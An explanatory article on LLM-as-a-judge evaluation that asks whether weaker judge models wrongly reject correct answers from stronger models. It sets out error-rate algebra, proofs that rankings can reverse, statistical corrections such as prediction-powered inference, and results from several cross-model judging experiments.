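# Do weaker judges penalize correct but unfamiliar answers from stronger models?

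## What is a weaker judge, and what mistakes can it make?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now grade a large share of what other language models write. In the usual arrangement, called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model), one model receives a question and another model's answer, and returns a score, a preference or a verdict. The model that wrote the answer is the generator. The model or person that scores it is the judge, or the verifier if the only possible verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect".

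A judge is weaker than a generator if it solves fewer of the tasks being judged. A stronger model will sometimes give a correct answer that the judge would never have given, and the judge may mark it wrong. If this happens regularly, scores understate how good the best models are, and training on those scores pushes models towards answers that are familiar to their judges. The evidence that it happens regularly is mixed. The best-documented failure is the opposite one, where weaker judges accept strong models' mistakes. Weaker judges do reject correct answers, but mostly on hard questions and when the answer conflicts with the judge's own.

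### Who grades AI answers, and how

People were the first to grade answers, and they still grade some, but experts are slow and expensive. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that older automatic methods mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which misses much of what makes an answer good. A model judge can follow instructions about what to look for, and it costs little per answer.

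Judges are most visibly used to rank models. Developers run a judge over a large set of answers and report the share it marks correct, or the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) observes that judges are most needed for newly released models, which are likely to be better than the available judge in at least some ways.

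Judges also choose among samples. A generator can attempt the same problem many times, and a verifier discards the attempts it judges wrong. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 64 attempts per problem and filtered them this way, without giving the verifier an answer key.

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model produces answers and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well. A short program can supply the score when the answer is a number in a fixed format, but not when it is a proof or a formula that people can write in many equivalent ways. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives these as the reasons for using a model as the judge. The judge is often an older or smaller model. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Alibaba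 used its earlier Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score the new Qwen3 models' answers against a reference, which avoids the false rejections that strict formatting rules produce. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score in the baseline runs comes from Qwen3-8B, a small model that answers yes or no to each item on a list of criteria. Some developers use no separate judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek let the model in training grade its own work on tasks that are hard to check.

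The format of the verdict affects which mistakes a judge can make. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pointwise judging, where the judge scores one answer at a time, from pairwise judging, where it picks the better of two, and listwise judging, where it ranks a whole set. A judge can be inconsistent across formats, for example by scoring answer A at 5 and answer B at 4 but preferring B when it sees them side by side. A single score can also combine several criteria. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge give one score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together, so a correct answer can lose points for being unclear or unhelpful.

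The judge may or may not see a reference answer, which is a trusted solution to compare against. With a reference, a weak judge only has to recognise whether two answers match, but a correct answer may fail to match if it is right in a way the reference does not cover. Without a reference, the judge relies on its own knowledge, and Li and colleagues warn of poor results in fields where it has little knowledge. A weaker judge is in this position when it assesses a stronger generator's answers on hard material.

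A reward model is a different kind of judge. Developers train it on pairs of answers labeled with which one people preferred, and it then outputs a number with no explanation. While a prompted judge takes its criteria from the instructions, *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that a reward model's criteria come from its training data.

### Why use a judge that knows less?

Checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Anyone can confirm a factorisation by multiplying the factors, but finding the prime factors of a large number may be too hard. Zhou and colleagues give this example and one from convex optimisation, where a certificate can show that a proposed solution is optimal. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes this computational gap from a factual one (recognising a name is easier than recalling it) and an aesthetic one (readers can tell that Shakespeare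 is good without being able to write like him).

They tested the factual gap by teaching invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, to eight open models from four families. In every family, the models could distinguish the right cure from a wrong one before they could produce it. But when the researchers then trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models produced the new answer while still accepting the old one as well.

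*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some evidence for mathematics. Three generator models graded the individual steps of their own solutions to open-ended problems, with human annotations as the standard. All three graded steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps. This is a modest result, since a model could match the rate at which it wrote correct steps by approving every step. Because each model graded its own work, the result applies only indirectly to judges weaker than the generator.

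Checking can also lose its advantage over solving. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a question with many correct answers may be harder to mark than to answer, because a judge has to decide every borderline case while a generator needs to find only one correct answer. Zhou and colleagues also found that verifiers tend to work out their own solution and compare, so a judge that is weak at solving a problem brings the same weakness to checking it.

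### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier makes a false rejection when it marks a correct answer wrong, and a false acceptance when it marks a wrong answer correct. Two rates describe how often it avoids these errors:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The false rejections are the remainder, 1 − TPR.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The false acceptances are the remainder, 1 − TNR.

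Statisticians call these quantities sensitivity and specificity. In pairwise judging, the better answer counts as the correct one, so a false rejection happens when the judge picks the worse answer.

A judge that accepts every answer has a perfect true positive rate (TPR) but a true negative rate (TNR) of zero, and its overall accuracy hides this difference. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can still overstate or understate a model's accuracy by ten points, depending on how its errors divide between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. That error can be larger than the gap between leading models, which is often only a few points.

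### What would count as a penalty on unfamiliar answers

An answer can be "unfamiliar" to a judge in three ways. First, its text may be improbable, meaning that the judge would have given its words low probability if predicting them one by one. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which is calculated from the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) and is low when the text is predictable. Second, the answer may differ from the one the judge would have given. Third, it may be unlike the answers in the judge's training data. Reward models are especially vulnerable to this last problem because their criteria come only from that data.

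An answer can easily be unfamiliar in one of these senses and not in the others. "The answer is 12" is predictable text, but it contradicts a judge whose own answer is 14. A solution in unusual notation may be improbable text and still match the judge's own answer. A reward model trained only on short chat replies may do badly with a forty-page proof, even if the steps are predictable and everybody accepts the conclusion. So a study that finds a penalty for one kind of unfamiliarity has not shown that the others are penalized too.

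In each sense, though, a systematic penalty comes to the same thing: among equally correct answers, the judge accepts the unfamiliar ones less often. In symbols,

P(accept | correct, unfamiliar) < P(accept | correct, familiar).

The definition specifies "equally correct" answers because unusual answers may be wrong more often, so low marks for them are weak evidence of bias on their own. Difficulty also has to stay fixed. Hard questions probably lead to more unusual answers and more mistaken verdicts, so a comparison across questions could show a gap even if unfamiliarity had no effect. The best-controlled test gives the same judge two correct answers to the same question, one familiar and one unfamiliar.

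A judge might also be stricter with all unfamiliar answers, right or wrong. It would then catch more errors, and its overall accuracy might even rise, although it would reject more answers that are correct but unfamiliar.

### What the errors do to scores

Let b be the generator's true accuracy. The judge accepts a share TPR of the correct answers and a share 1 − TNR of the wrong ones, so the measured score is b × TPR + (1 − b)(1 − TNR). Subtracting b gives what Dorner and colleagues call the judge bias:

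measured score − true score = (1 − TNR)(1 − b) − (1 − TPR)b.

The first term is the credit gained from wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second is the credit lost on correct answers it rejects. A strong generator gives few wrong answers that the judge could accept and many correct ones that it could reject. The judge's errors therefore tend to affect a strong generator's score less favorably than a weak generator's, even when the error rates are the same for both.

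Take a judge with a TPR of 0.85 and a TNR of 0.6, and then let the TPR fall for the stronger generator only:

| Generator | True accuracy | TPR | TNR | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50% | 0.85 | 0.6 | 62.5% |
| Stronger, same error rates | 90% | 0.85 | 0.6 | 80.5% |
| Stronger, more false rejections | 90% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 58% |

If the judge's TPR and TNR are the same for both generators, a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 18. The gap is multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, called Youden's J, which is 0.45 here. With equal rates, the judge keeps the generators in the right order as long as J is positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a judge overstates accuracy when the true value is below (1 − TNR)/(2 − TPR − TNR), about 73% here, and understates it above that point. The paper also recommends a correction that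 Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which adds TNR − 1 to the measured score and divides the result by J. Here, it turns a measured 80.5% back into the true 90%.

In the last row, the stronger generator scores 58%, which is below the weaker one. Any TPR under 0.65 would have the same result. If the person applying the correction still believes that the TPR is 0.85, the correction changes the 58% to 40%, which is even further from the truth.

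If the rates are equal, the judge's general inaccuracy is enough to explain why the strong generator loses points, without any appeal to unfamiliar answers. Unequal rates are the suspected penalty, which can arise even if the judge does not react to which model wrote the answer. Suppose the judge accepts 85% of familiar correct answers and 35% of unfamiliar ones. If half of the stronger model's correct answers are unfamiliar and none of the weaker model's are, the stronger model's TPR is 0.6 and the weaker model's is 0.85. Dorner and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, an entire ranking can reverse.

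A judge's error rates can differ between the models it judges. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two smaller models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8% correctly. The judge's raw scores reversed that ranking, with 69.9% for Gemma and 82.6% for Qwen. In the calibration sample, Mistral Large had accepted about 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

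This is the flip from the table, with real models, but it is weak evidence that judges penalize unfamiliar answers. Fiedler did not measure how familiar the answers were to the judge, or show that Mistral Large was the weaker model. The judge also had to decide whether each model's reasoning, shown without the final answer letter, was accurate and sufficient, so it may have rejected correct answers because their explanations were thin. A second judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, accepted the same 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers, even though the two models come from the same family. This suggests that the rejections had more to do with the answers than with either judge.

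## Can a weaker judge rank better models in the wrong order?

A weaker judge can rank better models in the wrong order, and in one simple setup it must. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that answers the test questions itself and then grades other models against its own answers, so its mistakes become mistakes in the answer key. A model loses a point whenever it is right and the key is wrong, so a model that is better than the judge can lose points by improving.

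### When the judge's answers are the key

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can rank models in exactly the reverse of their true order. This happens when every question has two possible answers and each tested model is right wherever the judge is right. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong.

To see why, let a be the judge's accuracy and b the accuracy of a tested model.

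1. On a share a of the questions, the judge and the model are both right. Their answers match, and the model gets the point.
2. On the other questions the judge is wrong. Only one wrong answer exists, so the model matches the judge only by being wrong too.
3. All of the model's mistakes fall on those questions, and they make up a share 1 − b of the test. Each mistake earns a point.

The measured score is therefore a + (1 − b). Since a is the same for every tested model, each extra point of true accuracy lowers the measured score by one point.

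Suppose a judge correctly answers 80 of the 100 questions on a test. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and Model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more.

| Model | Right where the judge is wrong | True score | Measured score, two options | Measured score, wrong answers never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 20 | 85 | 95 | 80 |
| B | 15 of 20 | 95 | 85 | 80 |

Model B is ten points more accurate than model A, but the judge scores it ten points lower. The judge accepts every wrong answer, because each one matches the judge's own answer, but it accepts only 94% of A's correct answers and 84% of B's. Youden's J is negative for both models, meaning the judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one.

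The last column of the table shows how the result weakens when a question has many possible wrong answers. If neither model ever repeats the judge's wrong answer, no wrong answer matches the key, and both models score 80. They tie rather than being ranked in the wrong order. In general, the measured score is a + c(1 − b), where c is the chance that the model repeats the judge's wrong answer when both are wrong. With four options and wrong answers picked at random, c is one third. A then scores 85 and B about 82, so the order is still backwards, but by about three points instead of ten.

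The other assumption, that the tested models are right wherever the judge is right, is rarely exactly true. Dorner and colleagues defend it as an approximation, citing a 2020 finding by Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra that when one classifier beats another, it mostly gets the same items right, plus some others. If the assumption fails badly, the judge may rank the models correctly. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. Model C is right on 70 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20, while model D is right on 78 and 12. Their true scores are 80 and 90. If each question has two possible answers, the judge gives them 80 and 86, which preserves the order because 8 of D's 10 extra right answers are on questions the judge also gets right, where a right answer raises the judge's score.

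Dorner and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question and 57 subjects. They first used the answers of GPT-4, which gets 84% of the questions right, as the answer key. With it they graded Claude Sonnet and a series of fictitious improved versions, made by changing some of Claude's wrong answers to right ones. This heavily distorted the ranking. They then used Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate, to grade the ten models that led a public MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. The order of these real models changed a great deal but did not reverse completely.

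### Why high agreement does not protect a ranking

Developers often defend a judge by reporting how often its verdicts agree with those of experts. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, agreement is about 85%. Agreement this high doesn't guarantee that the judge will rank models correctly. Even a judge with 90% agreement can misstate a model's accuracy by ten points, and it can overstate one model's accuracy while understating another's.

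Suppose this judge's errors are all false acceptances on a model with 88% accuracy and all false rejections on a model with 93% accuracy. The first model would score 98% and the second 83%. A judge with agreement rate r is therefore only guaranteed to rank two models correctly if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points at 90% agreement. Dorner and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing the order of leading models would require more than 99% agreement on every model in the ranking.

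High agreement is not necessary for a correct ranking either. Dorner and colleagues also built a judge that gives the correct MMLU answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. It preserved the ranking almost perfectly because random errors affect all models alike.

Something similar happened with a real judge on the law questions in Fiedler's experiment. Mistral Large scored Gemma 3 at 72% when its true accuracy was 33%, and Qwen 2.5 at 70% when its true accuracy was 31%. It overstated both by about 39 points, so the gap between them came out almost exactly right. This was luck, since the same judge ranked the two models in the wrong order on biology.

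### Judges that read the answer

The reversal proof covers judges that compare answers with their own, but by itself it does not extend to judges that read a worked solution, because the solution can lead them to correct their own wrong answers.

In the example, the ranking depends on how the judge grades the 20 questions it would get wrong. On these questions, let g be the chance that it accepts a correct solution, which contradicts its own first answer, and let w be the chance that it accepts a wrong solution that agrees with that answer. Each time a model replaces a wrong solution with a correct one, its expected score changes by g − w. Marking against a key means g = 0 and w = 1, the worst possible case. If the judge accepts 60% of the correct solutions and 90% of the wrong ones, model A scores 96.5 and model B 93.5, so the order is still wrong. If g is larger than w, the order is right,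 even though the judge could not have solved any of these questions alone.

Only experiments can show how large g and w are. A judge that relies on its own answer when assessing another would have a low g. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so g may be low.

When judges read whole answers, leaderboards do change with the judge, though less drastically than the proof might suggest. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compares rankings on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. A Gemini judge ordered about 8 of 45 pairs of models differently from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 13 differently from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the leaderboard, where even a single judge has trouble separating neighboring models. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges scored the same five models on MT-Bench,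 and three different models came first depending on the judge. On a second benchmark, MindEval, only the weakest judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, disagreed with the panel about the winner. That fits the idea that weak judges misrank models, but the panel's ranking was the judges' own average, which might also be wrong.

### Correcting a judge with a few trusted labels

A ranking will be right, given enough data, if the estimate of each model's accuracy is unbiased. Experts can make this possible by checking a small random sample of every model's answers. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the experts' labels with a much larger number of judge verdicts. For one model, it could go like this:

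1. The judge marks 10,000 answers and accepts 80% of them.
2. Experts and the judge both mark another 200 answers from the same source. The experts accept 180 (90%) and the judge accepts 162 (81%).
3. On these 200 answers the judge's score was 9 points too low.
4. Adding 9 points to the 80% from the large set gives an estimate of 89%.

In general,

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (expert verdict − judge verdict) on the small set.

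The correction comes from the tested model's own answers, so the estimate is unbiased whatever pattern the judge's errors follow, even if the judge reverses rankings. But an unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose the judge's 162 acceptances include 160 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, so it wrongly rejected 20 correct ones. The standard error of the corrected estimate is about 2.3 points. Using the experts' 200 labels alone gives a standard error of 2.1 points, so adding the 10,000 judge verdicts makes the estimate slightly less precise.

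A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the experts' plain average. The corrected estimate gets more weight the more expert and judge verdicts vary together. Here its weight is about 0.45, the combined estimate is 89.5%, and the standard error falls to 1.7 points. Matching that standard error without a judge would take about 310 expert labels.

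### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat PPI++ when the labeled answers are a random sample and every verdict is either "correct" or "incorrect". Even with unlimited judge verdicts, n trusted labels give at most the precision of n/(1 − ρ²) trusted labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones.

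Their main theorem concerns a judge whose agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's accuracy b. For such a judge, ρ² is at most one half, so using the judge can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. Even a fairly accurate judge can meet this condition when the tested model is strong. If the model is 95% accurate, the limit applies to any judge with agreement between 50% and 95%, and a judge that accepted every answer would already reach 95%.

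The shorter of the paper's two proofs treats the verdicts as forecasts:

1. Replace each verdict with the probability f that the answer is correct, given that verdict. In the example above, 160 of the 162 accepted answers were correct, so "accept" becomes 99%. Of the 38 rejected answers, 20 were correct, so "reject" becomes 53%.
2. The expected squared error of such a forecast is f(1 − f). The probability it puts on the wrong outcome is, on average, 2f(1 − f). The squared error is therefore half of the probability placed on the wrong outcome.
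3. If the judge's agreement is at most b, its forecasts put an average probability of at least 1 − b on the wrong outcome. (This step needs a separate proof.) The squared error is then at least (1 − b)/2.
4. Without a judge, the best forecast is b for every answer, and its squared error is b(1 − b). The share of this error that the judge removes is ρ². It is at most 1 − 1/(2b), which cannot exceed one half.

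When a model is right 90% of the time, even an answer that this judge rejects is more likely right than wrong (53% in the first step). A rejection therefore carries little information, which explains much of the difficulty.

The gain can be far smaller than a factor of two. If the tested model is right wherever the judge is right, and the questions have two answers, the judge's verdicts increase the value of the labels by at most 12.5%. For models A and B in the earlier example, the increase is about 1%. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found a factor below two in nearly every case. With yes-or-no verdicts, the exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge report probabilities raised the factor a little, but it did not exceed two when the tested model was stronger than the judge.

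The theorem compares the judge's accuracy at judging with the tested model's accuracy at the task. So if checking is much easier than solving, a judge can avoid the limit even when it solves fewer problems than the tested model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could make the labels up to four times as valuable.

### What other corrections have to assume

PPI requires new trusted labels for each model. The Rogan-Gladen correction needs fewer labels if the same error rates apply to every model, but a penalty on unfamiliar answers would make the rates differ. Fiedler tried using one model's error rates for both models on the biology questions, where Mistral Large had ranked Gemma and Qwen in the wrong order. Correcting both scores with error rates from Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, although it was truly about 5 points ahead. PPI++, with the same total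 number of labels split between the two models, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches mathematically and finds that PPI is also more precise than Rogan-Gladen. This result assumes that the answers given trusted labels are chosen at random. Experts would break this assumption if they labeled only the answers that are easy to check, which is tempting on frontier tasks.

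Some methods do model the judge's errors, but estimate them from the tested model's own answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this approach to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety threshold. They assume that the judge's verdicts carry some information, meaning that Youden's J is not zero. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, every practical method they tried fell well short of a test that was given the judge's exact error rates.

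In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this drawback by limiting the judge's possible error rates. Their method estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but keeps the judge's rates within ranges calculated from the labeled answers. Each range has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given those labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced the error by about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

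However, the estimate can be biased if the true rates lie outside the ranges, and the paper's analysis of fixed error rates shows that more data does not remove this kind of bias. For a strong model with only 10% of its answers being failures, misjudging the judge's false rejection rate biases the estimate nine times as much as an equal mistake about its false acceptance rate. The main experiments provide little evidence about weaker judges, though, because they used Llama judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters to evaluate much smaller or older models.

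Other methods use no trusted labels but require more assumptions. Adding judges has limited benefit because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 judges was equivalent to about two independent votes on three language-inference tasks.

In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how well each judge distinguishes good models from bad ones, and give more weight to the judges that do it better. But the same comparisons would fit equally well if the ranking were reversed and every judge preferred the worse model. The method rules this out by assuming that all judges prefer better models on the whole. If every judge were like the one that marked models A and B, the method would return the reversed ranking,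 and more data would make that ranking look more certain.

A similar problem affects attempts to subtract a known bias, such as a preference for elaborate answers. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that pairwise verdicts cannot separate the bias from real quality. If elaborate answers win more often, they may be better or the judge may favor elaboration, and the verdicts would be the same either way. Any correction therefore depends on a prior assumption, usually that elaboration and quality are unrelated. The same algebra applies to any fixed trait of an answer, including how unfamiliar it is to the judge. If stronger models write less familiar answers and lose, an experimenter cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether the judge is penalizing unfamiliarity or the answers are worse. The experimenter can find out by adding trusted labels or by showing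 the judge the same content in two forms.

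## Do judges reject correct answers more often when a stronger model wrote them?

On problems that weak and strong models can both solve, judges accept a stronger model's correct answers slightly more often than a weaker model's. The difference is much larger for wrong answers, which judges accept far more often when a stronger model wrote them. However, judges reject many correct answers to hard problems, and the experiments that compare stronger and weaker models leave out the problems that only the strongest models can solve.

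### Fifteen models judging one another

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest test, using 15 models as both generators and verifiers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 problems on reasoning in ordinary language. Every problem had a known answer, which the verifier did not see. The verifier read the problem and a worked solution, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

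Strong models correctly answer more hard problems than weak models do, so a simple comparison of their correct answers would be unfair. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured TPR only on problems that every generator had solved at least once in 64 attempts. For each problem, they randomly chose one correct answer per generator, and they averaged the results over eight such draws. For TNR they did the same with problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

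Most of the resulting TPRs were above 0.7, and they rose towards 1 as the generator got stronger. TNR fell by much more. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The same pattern appeared in all three subject areas and with nearly every verifier.

Weak models make mistakes that are easy to see. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues checked this explanation by having GPT-4.1-mini look through wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors and missing conclusions. These flaws became less common as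 the generators got stronger.

This leniency towards strong models' mistakes can make a judge's scores look more accurate than its verdicts are. Suppose two models are 50% and 80% accurate, and a judge accepts 95% of the correct answers from each. If it also rejects 68% of the wrong answers from each, they score 63.5% and 82.4%, so the true gap of 30 points shrinks to 19. If it still rejects 68% of the weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of the stronger model's, the stronger model scores 92.6% and the gap is 29 points, which is almost right only because the judge missed most of the stronger model's mistakes.

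The small rise in TPR is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its final result was right, but weak models sometimes reach the right result by bad reasoning. If judges often reasonably reject such solutions, this lowers TPR on weak models' answers and could hide a small penalty on strong models' answers.

### Why judges reject correct answers to hard problems

Zhou and colleagues also sorted the problems by difficulty, measured by the 15 models' average success rate. TPR fell steadily as the problems got harder, across model families and subject areas, while TNR showed no consistent trend.

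For example, GPT-4o, as the judge, rejected a correct answer from the small model Qwen2.5-3B on one of the hardest mathematics problems. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? Bob's bag holds six balls when he draws, and two of them have the color Alice moved, so the answer is 1/3. GPT-4o counted only the case where Bob returns the same ball Alice had moved, gave the probability as 1/5, and marked 1/3 wrong.

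In this case the judge was far stronger overall than the generator. A judge can reject a correct answer whenever it is wrong about the question, whichever model is better on average. A stronger generator creates more opportunities for this because it more often answers correctly where the judge is wrong.

To find out how common this is, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts. On hard problems, it found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections. Some of the remaining 61% may contain mistakes that GPT-4.1-mini missed, and others must have a different cause. The analysis covered only GPT-4o, so the share with mistakes could be higher for judges that solve fewer problems.

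On hard reasoning questions with three or four options, judges did worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues explain this with the extreme case of a judge that always gets the answer wrong and accepts only answers that match its own. This judge rejects every correct answer, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0%. With three options, two are wrong, so a generator that picks a wrong answer at random matches the judge half the time. The judge therefore rejects only half of the wrong answers, and its true negative rate (TNR) is 50%. The average of the two rates is 25%, compared with 50% for coin-flipping.

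The same habit would be harder to notice in open-ended mathematics. Two wrong answers rarely match there, so the judge would reject almost everything, right or wrong. Its TNR would be close to 1 and the average close to 50%, which looks like guessing even though the judge would be rejecting every correct answer.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters judge one another's answers on nine benchmarks. Within each model family, larger judges rejected a smaller share of correct answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted did not fall reliably and often rose, especially when the judge and the generator came from the same family. So weaker judges reject more correct answers, but this result alone does not show that they reject stronger models' correct answers more often than weaker models'.

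Using a stronger model as the judge also helps less on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but the two models judged answers to those problems almost equally well. Each model's true positive and true negative rates averaged about 0.7.

### The problems that only strong models can solve

The comparison between generators used only problems that all 15 models had solved at least once. One of the 15 was Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, so the comparison excluded any problem that this very small model never solved, even if the other 14 did. This kept the comparison fair, but it removed the problems where a penalty on strong models would matter most.

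This can hide a lot. For example, suppose a test has 70 problems that both a weak and a strong model solve, and 30 that only the strong model solves.

| Problems | Weak model's correct answers accepted | Strong model's correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 70 that both solve | 90% | 95% |
| 30 that only the strong model solves | none to judge | 50% |
| All 100 | 90% | 81.5% |

On the shared problems, the judge rejects the strong model's correct answers slightly less often than the weak model's. Over the whole test, it rejects them nearly twice as often (18.5% against 10%). An experiment limited to the shared problems would find no penalty.

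The last row shows a bias against the strong model only if the judge would have rejected fewer of a weak model's correct answers to the same 30 problems. If it would have rejected half of those too, the cause is the difficulty of the problems rather than who wrote the answers. The strong model would still lose points, because it is the only one that answers these problems correctly.

The results on difficulty make a pattern like this plausible. TPR was lowest on the hardest quarter of problems, and the results include correct answers to problems that the weaker generators never solved. But the results pool answers from all generators, so they cannot show whether the judges would have accepted the same solution from a different generator.

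### When the weaker model is the one that is right

An earlier experiment also found that judges tended to prefer answers from stronger models. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed judges two answers to a mathematics problem and asked whether the first, the second, both or neither was correct. Eight open models wrote and judged the answers, on three datasets ranging from grade-school word problems to competition problems.

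When exactly one answer was right, the judges did well if that answer came from the model that was better on that dataset, and for some pairs the best judge was correct almost every time. If the right answer came from the worse model, judges were often correct less than 20% of the time, below the 25% expected from choosing among the four verdicts at random.

This looks like strong favoritism, but some of it may have another explanation. It is unusual for a weak model to solve a problem that a strong model misses, and a judge similar to the strong model will probably miss that problem too. The judge may then reject the correct answer because it differs from the judge's own. Stephan and colleagues focused on four large judges, which were often stronger than the models they judged, so their result provides little evidence about weak judges. Also, a judge that answered "both" had accepted the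 correct answer, so not every wrong verdict was a rejection of it.

Stephan and colleagues suspected that judges were responding to how better models write. They trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts from the words in the two answers, or only from the sequence of parts of speech. The classifiers were right about 70 to 75% of the time. This fits their suspicion but does not prove it, because writing style can reveal which model wrote an answer, and better models are right more often. Even a judge that assessed only the reasoning would therefore give partly predictable verdicts.

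The judges' bias towards better models helped them rank the models. The large judges consistently chose the better model's answers more often, and judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of pairs. Many of these smaller judges were weaker than the models they ranked. The complete reversal that Dorner and colleagues proved possible did not happen in this setting, where judges read worked solutions instead of marking against their own answer key.

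### Judges trained on older models' answers

Developers often train judge models on answers from models available at the time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a judge evaluates answers from later, stronger models.

The researchers divided the answer-writing models into a weak group, which solved 17 to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42 to 50%. They then trained three models as judges, using three training methods for each. The judges saw pairs of answers to the same problem, one right and one wrong, both written by the same model. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and scored a point only if it chose the right answer both times.

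All nine judges trained on the weak group's answers did worse on the strong group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge more than mathematical reasoning, the drop was only 0.1 to 1.8 points. The untrained models had the same difficulty, so the drop probably isn't entirely due to training judges on one kind of answer and testing them on another. The table gives each judge's score on strong models' answers minus its score on weak models' answers, in points, for the mathematics problems. The ranges cover the three training methods.

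| Model used as judge | Before training | Trained on weak models' answers | Trained on strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.0 | −5.5 to −3.2 | −1.9 to +1.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −4.7 | −4.0 to −1.6 | +1.3 to +2.0 |
| Mistral-24B | −2.7 | −6.2 to −0.9 | +1.9 to +3.4 |

On average, the judges scored 3.5 points lower on strong models' answers before training and 3.6 points lower after training on weak models' answers. So the training neither created the gap nor closed it.

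When trained on strong models' answers, eight of the nine judges did better on those answers than on weak models' answers, reversing the earlier difference. This is better evidence that familiarity matters, because the judges did better on the kind of answers they had trained on. Compared with judges trained on weak models' answers, these judges scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on strong models' answers, and between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher on weak models' answers.

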